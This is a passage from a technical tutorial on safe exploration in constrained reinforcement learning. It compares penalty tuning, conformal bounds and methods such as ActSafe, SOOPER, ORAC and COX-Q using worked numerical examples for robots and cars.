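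The usual reply is that a violation will raise κ again. If B's true cost is 8, the first run on it raises κ from 2 to 2.5. B's inflated cost is then 3.12, even if the model still predicts 2, so the agent returns to A. But two more episodes on A lower κ enough to allow B again. Refitting the model should correct the prediction and end the cycle. If it doesn't, the agent will choose B in about two runs out of seven, because that mixture has an average cost of exactly 3.

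Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, prove a guarantee for a rule of the same form. Suppose that whenever κ stays at or above some value $\kappa_{\text{safe}}$ for $K$ episodes, their average cost is within the limit. If κ starts at $\kappa_1$, no higher than $\kappa_{\text{safe}}$, and no episode can cost more than $c_{\max}$, then after $t\ge K$ episodes

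$$\text{average cost}\;\le\;C+\frac{1}{t}\left(\frac{\kappa_{\text{safe}}-\kappa_1}{\alpha}+K\,c_{\max}\right).$$

With $\kappa_{\text{safe}}=5$, $\kappa_1=4$, α = 0.1, $K=1$ and $c_{\max}=20$, the average over 100 episodes is at most 3.3. The proof requires no assumption about the model's accuracy. But the bound covers only the average, and it requires a safe value of κ that remains safe. If the ensemble's disagreement shrinks while its predictions remain wrong, a κ that was once large enough may no longer be.

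Their robot experiment shows that slow feedback can be dangerous. A simulated robot had to cross a recorded crowd while feedback adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people. At the lowest of four learning rates, it hit someone. At the other three, it crossed safely in 16 to 17 seconds, although it came within 1.3 metres of a person each time. A planner fixed at a cautious setting never reached the goal. These results come from one scene, and the feedback adjusted a weight on distance, not on uncertainty.

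Lowering the penalty κ during training is acceptable when violations do little harm, can be reversed and are quickly measured, as when a robot briefly runs too fast. It is unacceptable when one violation could injure someone or destroy the robot, or when the limit applies to every episode, because the rule detects that κ is too low only after the harm has happened.

Lowering the penalty this way also fails when disasters are rare. Suppose each run of B has a 1% chance of a crash with a cost of 1,000, and otherwise has a cost of zero. Its expected cost is 10, but each clean run lowers κ by 0.3. If κ starts at 2, it reaches zero after seven clean runs. The chance that the first seven runs are all clean is 93%, so the penalty will probably be gone before the first crash.

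### Adjusting something other than κ

Some work from 2026 uses measured or estimated cost to control a different setting. Li and colleagues keep CAL's augmented Lagrangian and limit how far exploratory actions may move from the current policy. Suppose the limit is 10, the predicted cost is 7 and each unit of movement adds 2. The agent may then move at most 1.5 units. Recent measured cost also adjusts the maximum distance, which is meant to shrink when the agent has been over the limit. (The printed formula appears to have the wrong sign, so check the code before reusing it.)

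This keeps low measured cost from directly weakening the estimates used to train the policy. It still relies on the safety critic to determine how far is safe, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't control cost effectively early in training, when the critic is unreliable.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits how many times likelier the new policy can be than a known safe policy to produce the same behaviour. It uses the safe policy's own data to choose a cap that meets a stated risk tolerance. If the safe policy takes B in 2% of runs and the cap is 5, the new policy can take B in up to about 10%. The relaxation relies on some evidence about B, which the feedback rule for κ doesn't require. But if the safe policy never takes B, the new policy can't take it either. The guarantee also holds on average across situations, so it may provide little assurance about a particular decision.

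*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts a weight on cost itself, as a Lagrange multiplier does, and raises that weight when estimated cost exceeds a reference level. If the estimate is too low, the weight will also be too low, so measured cost is safer to use when it is available.

### A procedure for lowering κ

1. Check that the penalty is what excludes the better plans, and that the agent has had clear slack over many episodes. Leave out episodes in which it hardly moved. If a single violation would be unacceptable, don't lower κ on the strength of measured cost.

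2. For each rejected plan, calculate the weight at which it would pass, $(C-\hat c)/u$. For the warehouse robot, a plan with the median predicted cost of 1.1 and the median penalty of 1.7 would pass at κ = 0.53. Try the plans that a lower κ would admit in a simulator first. In that example, 13 of the 40 rejected plans exceeded the limit.

3. Lower κ only far enough to admit the next plan or small group of similar plans. Then hold it there until the agent has tried them several times and the model has been refitted and rechecked for calibration.

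4. Raise κ faster than it falls. In the example where B really costs 8 and the model never learns this, making increases five times as fast as decreases cuts the share of runs on B from 29% to about 7%. Apply increases immediately, without averaging them with earlier safe episodes. The code should also store κ after flooring it. If it stores the raw sum, a long safe period can push that sum far below zero, and many violations may pass before κ rises.

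5. After a violation, go back to the last κ that had a clean record and find out whether the model underestimated the cost. Stop lowering κ when the slack is used up or when further reductions no longer raise the return.

6. Set the floor at the smallest κ that passed the calibration test, not at zero. If a plan would pass only below that floor, the agent needs data about the plan before it can use it.

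## Collecting the missing data without breaking the limit

An agent can look for the data it lacks while κ stays the same. Uncertainty still raises a plan's estimated cost, but it now also earns the agent a bonus. Among the plans that pass the pessimistic test, the agent therefore prefers those it can learn most from:

$$\max_\pi\;J_r(\pi)+w\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tilde J_c(\pi)\le C .$$

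$w$ is the weight on the exploration bonus. As $w$ grows, the agent gives up more return for information, but it cannot choose a plan that fails the test at any value of $w$. The bonus works only if $u$ measures epistemic uncertainty. If $u$ includes noise, the bonus never fades in unpredictable places, and the agent keeps going back to them without learning anything.

### How data on safe plans admit new ones

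The safe set contains the plans whose inflated cost is within the limit. Suppose the car's plans differ only in how close they pass to a single tire. Passing at 100 cm has a true cost of 0.10, and each centimetre closer adds 0.005. With a limit of 0.5, the true cost stays within the limit for every clearance down to 20 cm.

On a route it has driven $n$ times, the agent predicts the cost correctly and adds a penalty of $0.6/\sqrt n$. For a closer route, it adds 0.01 to this inflated cost for each centimetre closer, because its only information is that the cost rises by at most that much. After 4 runs at 100 cm the inflated cost is 0.40, so the car may go as close as 90 cm. The table shows how the boundary moves if the car completes 36 runs at 100 cm and then at each new boundary.

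| Clearance driven | True cost | Inflated cost after 36 runs | Closest clearance now allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 0.10 | 0.20 | 70 cm |
| 70 cm | 0.25 | 0.35 | 55 cm |
| 55 cm | 0.325 | 0.425 | 47.5 cm |

Each round moves the boundary half the remaining distance to 40 cm, where the true cost of 0.40 and the penalty of 0.10 add up to the limit of 0.50. With 144 runs per round, the boundary would approach 30 cm instead.

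The bonus matters when the intermediate plans earn less reward than the current one. Suppose the car earns 6 per run at 100 cm, 5 at clearances between 100 and 50 cm, and 10 at 50 cm or closer. An agent that pursues only reward stays at 100 cm, while an agent with a large enough bonus drives 36 times at 70 cm and 36 times at 55 cm, giving up 72 units of return. It can then pass at 50 cm, where it earns 4 more per run than at 100 cm and recovers the 72 units in 18 runs.

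### ActSafe explores first and pursues reward later

ActSafe, the method of As and colleagues, separates exploration from the task:

1. The designer supplies at least one policy that meets the limit, for example from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.
2. The agent fits a model and works out which dynamics its data still allow.
3. It considers only policies whose cost stays within the limit under all of those dynamics. From these it picks the one it expects to pass through the most uncertain states, whatever the reward.
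4. It runs that policy for one episode, adds the data and refits the model, which usually enlarges the safe set.
5. After a fixed number of such episodes, it starts to maximise reward under the same pessimistic limit.

In the theory, a new policy joins the safe set if it is close enough to a policy already in the set. The distance between the two policies is a very loose bound on how much their costs can differ. In a task of 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, if the new policy's actions shift each next state by just 1% of the noise level, the bound allows a difference of 100, which is the highest cost an episode can have. A bound of 0.1 would require a shift of only 0.001% of the noise level. In practice, As and colleagues therefore drop the distance and test each policy directly in the model.

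They also prove that, after enough exploration, the agent comes close to the best policy it could have reached safely. The required number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how long to explore, and a designer has to choose the number of episodes by experiment.

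ActSafe did well in the comparisons described earlier, against a version without pessimism and against a greedy explorer. On image-based navigation tasks with ten seeds each, it earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier agent from the same group, at a much lower cost. These results support using ActSafe to collect data safely, if a warm-up period without a safety requirement is acceptable.

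The main drawback is that the agent loses return while it explores. A warehouse robot would drive down every permitted aisle it was unsure about, including those with no bins. But the resulting model is useful for other tasks. On the pendulum and the cart, the agent explored for ten episodes without a task and then planned a swing-up with the model it had learned.

### SOOPER learns the task while it explores

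Wendl and colleagues call their agent SOOPER. It adds the bonus to the task reward from the start and relies on the cautious policy mentioned earlier, which they call the prior policy. Under the handover rule described earlier, the agent keeps control as long as

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau)+\gamma^t\,\tilde Q_c(s_t,a_t)\;<\;C .$$

The sum is the cost so far, and $\tilde Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy.

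Suppose the limit is 5 and there is no discounting. The car has incurred a cost of 2.0, and the proposed action followed by a cautious retreat has an inflated cost of 2.5. The total is 4.5, so the car goes ahead. A few steps later, the cost so far is 2.2 and the inflated cost of the retreat is 3.0. The total is now 5.2, so the prior policy takes over. The agent can enter an unfamiliar area one action at a time without showing that its whole plan is safe, as long as the cost so far plus the inflated cost of acting and then retreating stays within the limit.

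The agent trains in its learned model, where a handover ends the episode and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would earn from that point. Suppose a direct line would earn 12 without interference, but always triggers a handover after the car has earned 3, and the prior policy would earn at least 4 more. The direct line is then worth 7, while a slightly wider line needs no handover and earns 9, so the agent learns to take the wider line. If the model ignored handovers, the agent would expect 12 from the direct line and keep choosing it, although the real car would earn only about 7.

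The size of that final reward matters too. If the direct line triggers a handover in only half the runs, its average value is 9.5, which is higher than 9. If the agent received nothing for the handover, the line would appear to be worth 7.5 and the agent would avoid it. An arbitrary low reward would therefore be a new source of over-conservatism. Wendl and colleagues point out that earlier methods leave the designer to tune this reward.

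The experiments support ending the episode at the handover. Costs stayed high on the cart and racing tasks without this rule, but with it they fell, and the agent needed the prior policy less and less. Another version kept the handover on the real system but trained its policy directly on predicted cost. It stayed safe but learned more slowly and earned less reward.

The handover rule requires some slack. With a limit of zero, the total can never be below it, so the prior policy is always in control. The agent also has little freedom if the prior policy's inflated cost is close to the limit.

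Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the limit holds in every episode and total regret over $N$ episodes grows no faster than $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the model can still learn from the data. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, 100 times as many episodes would cut the bound on average regret by a factor of ten. But $\Gamma$ usually grows with $N$, and if it grows at least as fast as $N^{1/7}$, the bound no longer shows that average regret shrinks. The regret guarantee is therefore strongest for dynamics that are simple enough to learn quickly.

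### How well SOOPER has worked

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other methods on five simulated tasks, with five seeds each. SAILR also falls back on a safe policy, while CRPO and Primal-Dual are standard constrained methods with no guarantee of safety during learning. Every method started from the same prior policy, trained under slightly wrong dynamics.

SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. By the end of training, it had improved on the prior policy at least as much as any other method that stayed within the limit on the same task. This is good evidence that an agent can expand its safe set with neural networks, not only with the small Gaussian process models of the earlier experiments. However, average costs can stay within the limit even when a few runs exceed it.

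The race car is the strongest test, because the hardware added delays and disturbances that the simulator lacked. The car received commands 60 times a second, and the safety cost assigned to hitting a tire increased with speed. The roughly doubled return mentioned earlier is an average over five repetitions, and the car stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

Wendl and colleagues then repeated the experiment without a simulator-trained prior. They recorded about ten minutes of real driving and trained a pessimistic policy on that data. SOOPER again improved on its prior without exceeding the limit. But the recorded driving came from the earlier simulator-trained policy, so the experiment doesn't show how to get the first safe policy.

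The quality of the fallback also affects learning. In one navigation task, the goal was halved in size from 0.3 to 0.15 to make it harder to find. An agent that braked when too close to danger met the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose prior policy could already reach the larger goal. Agents that learned their main policy from scratch didn't succeed within 200 episodes, even if they had a good prior policy to fall back on. Starting from a useful policy may therefore matter as much as having a safe one.

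Wendl and colleagues also varied the weight on the exploration bonus on the cart task and found that regret was lowest at an intermediate weight. They explain that with a small bonus the agent explores too little and its safe set stays small, while with a large one it spends too many episodes gathering information. A large bonus did less harm as training continued, which makes sense because the bonus fades as the model improves.

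This supports using a bonus, but the evidence for the explanation is weaker. The researchers measured return, cost and regret, not the size of the safe set. A small bonus could also hurt an agent with no cost limit, because it wouldn't find the reward. Repeating the test at κ = 0 in a simulator would separate the two effects.

### Exploring with a less pessimistic estimate

Some methods collect data under a more optimistic cost estimate than the one they use to train the final policy. The estimates below are for the routes in the first car example, with κ = 1.

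| Route (limit 0.5) | True cost | Pessimistic, $\hat c+u$ | Average, $\hat c$ | Optimistic, $\hat c-u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide detour | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gap between tires | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Close to a tire | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

The average and optimistic estimates both allow the agent to go through the gap and collect the missing data, but they also allow the unsafe route close to a tire.

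*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ORAC, which shifts each exploratory action towards high reward and low cost, using optimistic estimates of both. ORAC builds on WCSAC, an agent that limits the average cost of its worst episodes. WCSAC can get stuck in much the same way as an agent that uses the penalty κu, although its caution is a response to randomness in the environment rather than to missing data.

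They showed this in a small maze with a cost limit of 5. The long path always costs 4. The short path usually costs 2, but costs 20 if a guard is present. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path's average cost is 4.7, which is within the limit. But a cautious agent should take the long path, because episodes with a guard on the short path go far over the limit.

| Chance of a guard | WCSAC found the long path | ORAC found the long path |
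|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% of runs | 100% |
| 10% | 30% of runs | 80% |

With ten training runs per setting, ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in 9 of 20, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The WCSAC agents that failed took neither path. The maze results are therefore good evidence that optimistic exploration can overcome an agent's over-caution.

The gains on larger tasks were smaller. On PointGoal1 at the stricter of two risk settings, ORAC earned 32.8 ± 2.4 and WCSAC 32.1 ± 1.3. In a simulation of a building's energy use, ORAC earned −1,299 and WCSAC −1,418, and both kept their worst-case cost within the limit of 720. A risk-neutral agent earned −606 but exceeded the limit, so the other two may have earned less mostly because they stayed within it, rather than because they were over-conservative.

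McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC does not enforce the limit while it collects data. Li and colleagues designed COX-Q to control cost during data collection as well. When the predicted cost is below the limit, COX-Q explores towards higher reward, within the cap on movement described earlier. When the predicted cost is above the limit, COX-Q removes any part of the step that would raise cost or lower reward.

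Suppose the reward slope is (1, 0), the cost slope is (0.6, 0.8) and λ is 0.5. The usual combined direction is (0.7, −0.4), which still raises cost slightly. COX-Q changes it to (0.64, −0.48), which raises reward and leaves cost unchanged.

Li and colleagues tested this in three simulated driving scenarios, two of which came up earlier. ORAC again uses the same type of critic as COX-Q, and CAL has no optimistic exploration. Each entry gives the number of unsafe events during training, then the number of collisions in 2,000 test runs.

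| Scenario | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544; 186 | 3,215; 97 | 1,665; 99 |
| Intersection | 739; 23 | 3,589; 18 | 1,123; 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675; 36 | 3,837; 28 | 1,794; 21 |

COX-Q had between 48% and 69% fewer unsafe events during training than ORAC, so controlling the exploratory step probably helps a good deal. CAL had the fewest unsafe events during training in every scenario, although it crashed more often afterwards. CAL uses a different critic, so its results don't isolate the effect of exploration, and each method had only one training run.

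None of these agents met the stated limit. Li and colleagues set it as low as 0.01 per episode so that the agent would keep having to trade reward against cost. They assigned a cost of 10 to a collision or to leaving the road. At the intersection, COX-Q had 12 collisions and left the road twice in 2,000 test runs, which gives an average cost of 0.07.

COX-Q controlled costs better on robot tasks with a speed limit, where they stayed near or below the cost limit for most of training. On navigation tasks, costs also ended below the limit, but early in training the critics underestimated cost and the agent exceeded the limit. The exploration rule made little difference there because the reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of the early steps. For tasks with rare accidents, better cost estimates may help more than better exploration.

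### Exploring only what the task needs

Expanding the whole safe set wastes data if most of it is irrelevant to the task. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021), the agent instead finds the best path to the goal under optimistic assumptions and follows it if it can establish that the path is safe. Otherwise, it looks for safe actions that would provide information about that path.

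The designer has to say which situations are alike. For example, a tightrope walker might practise on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. Steps on the low rope provide data about steps on the high one, so the walker learns about the dangerous rope without touching it. On two small problems, the method was either safer or needed less data than the alternatives. The method works only with finitely many states and assumes the agent already knows which actions are immediately dangerous.

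*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) compares its agent, CoLSAFE-MDP, with an early-stopping version of SNO-MDP. CoLSAFE-MDP expands the safe set as far as it can before it pursues reward. The SNO-MDP version stops expanding once the best policy leads into the interior of the known safe set.

On randomly generated grids, both methods earned similar rewards, so stopping early apparently lost little. On a map of Martian terrain, full expansion earned an average reward of 0.98 with no violations, while early stopping earned 0.57 with one. But the methods also estimate safety differently, so the gap may not come from early stopping. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 safe states on a grid with only 1,600 cells, which is puzzling. Their clearest gain is in computing time, with exploration taking 0.8 seconds instead of 10.7.

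### Asking a mentor

A human or a trusted controller can supply data that the agent can't collect safely. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that judges its plans by the worst plausible model and sometimes lets a mentor act in its place. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it hands over control falls towards zero. The result is for an idealised agent and doesn't guarantee that it will outperform the mentor.

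In the first car example, the gap between the tires has a predicted cost of 0.20, and the car has driven through it four times. With κ = 1, the penalty has to fall to 0.30 for the route to be allowed, which takes 12 runs in total. A human driver could supply the remaining eight as demonstrations, provided the driver visits the same states as the car would.

### When the unknown region stays out of reach

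Without a safe starting policy, nothing keeps the agent within the limit during its first episodes. A simulator, recorded data or a supervised warm-up can provide a first policy, but any error in that source carries over to the real system. If the starting policy is safe but uses nearly the whole limit, the agent may have too little room to explore.

**Calibrated uncertainty.** Calibration matters for the bonus as well as the penalty. If the uncertainty estimate is too low, the bonus doesn't steer the agent toward situations where its estimates are wrong. Li and colleagues warn that their critics' estimates may be too similar on unfamiliar actions because the critics are trained on each other's predictions. They suggest making the critics more diverse.

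**Smooth dynamics and costs.** In the clearance example, the agent assumed that cost rises by at most 0.01 per centimetre. If a cable stuck out 60 cm from the tire, the true cost could jump to 1, and the agent would hit the cable on its first run at 55 cm. Designers should mark known edges, such as stairs, by hand. Ordinary disturbances may be less of a problem, since SOOPER remained safe when Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1.

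**A safe way in and back.** The agent may be unable to reach a safe region that lies beyond an unsafe one. Roderick and colleagues also exclude "safe islands", where the agent could stay safely but from which it has no safe way back. In both cases, a larger bonus doesn't help, and the agent needs a mentor, a simulator or a new starting point.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method to try first | Main price |
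|---|---|---|
| A safe policy exists, and return matters during training | SOOPER | Needs slack and a reliable estimate of the cost of retreating |
| The same model will serve several tasks | ActSafe | Low return during exploration |
| Few states, a clear goal and known similarities | Roderick and colleagues' method | The designer must supply the similarities |
| Some violations in training are acceptable | COX-Q | No reliable control of cost early in training |
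| Training takes place only in a simulator | ORAC | Many violations while collecting data |
| No safe path leads to the unknown region | Mentor or outside data | Human time, and data that may not match the agent's own behaviour |

SOOPER suits the warehouse robot from the earlier diagnosis. The robot's current policy has an average cost of 0.4 against a limit of 2.0, so it can serve as the fallback and leaves room to explore. The typical plan through the unfamiliar aisle has an inflated cost of 2.8, which exceeds the limit. But the robot could drive a short way in and retreat while the total is still below 2.0, then go further on later shifts as the penalty falls. If even one collision in that aisle would be serious, an operator should drive the robot through it first.
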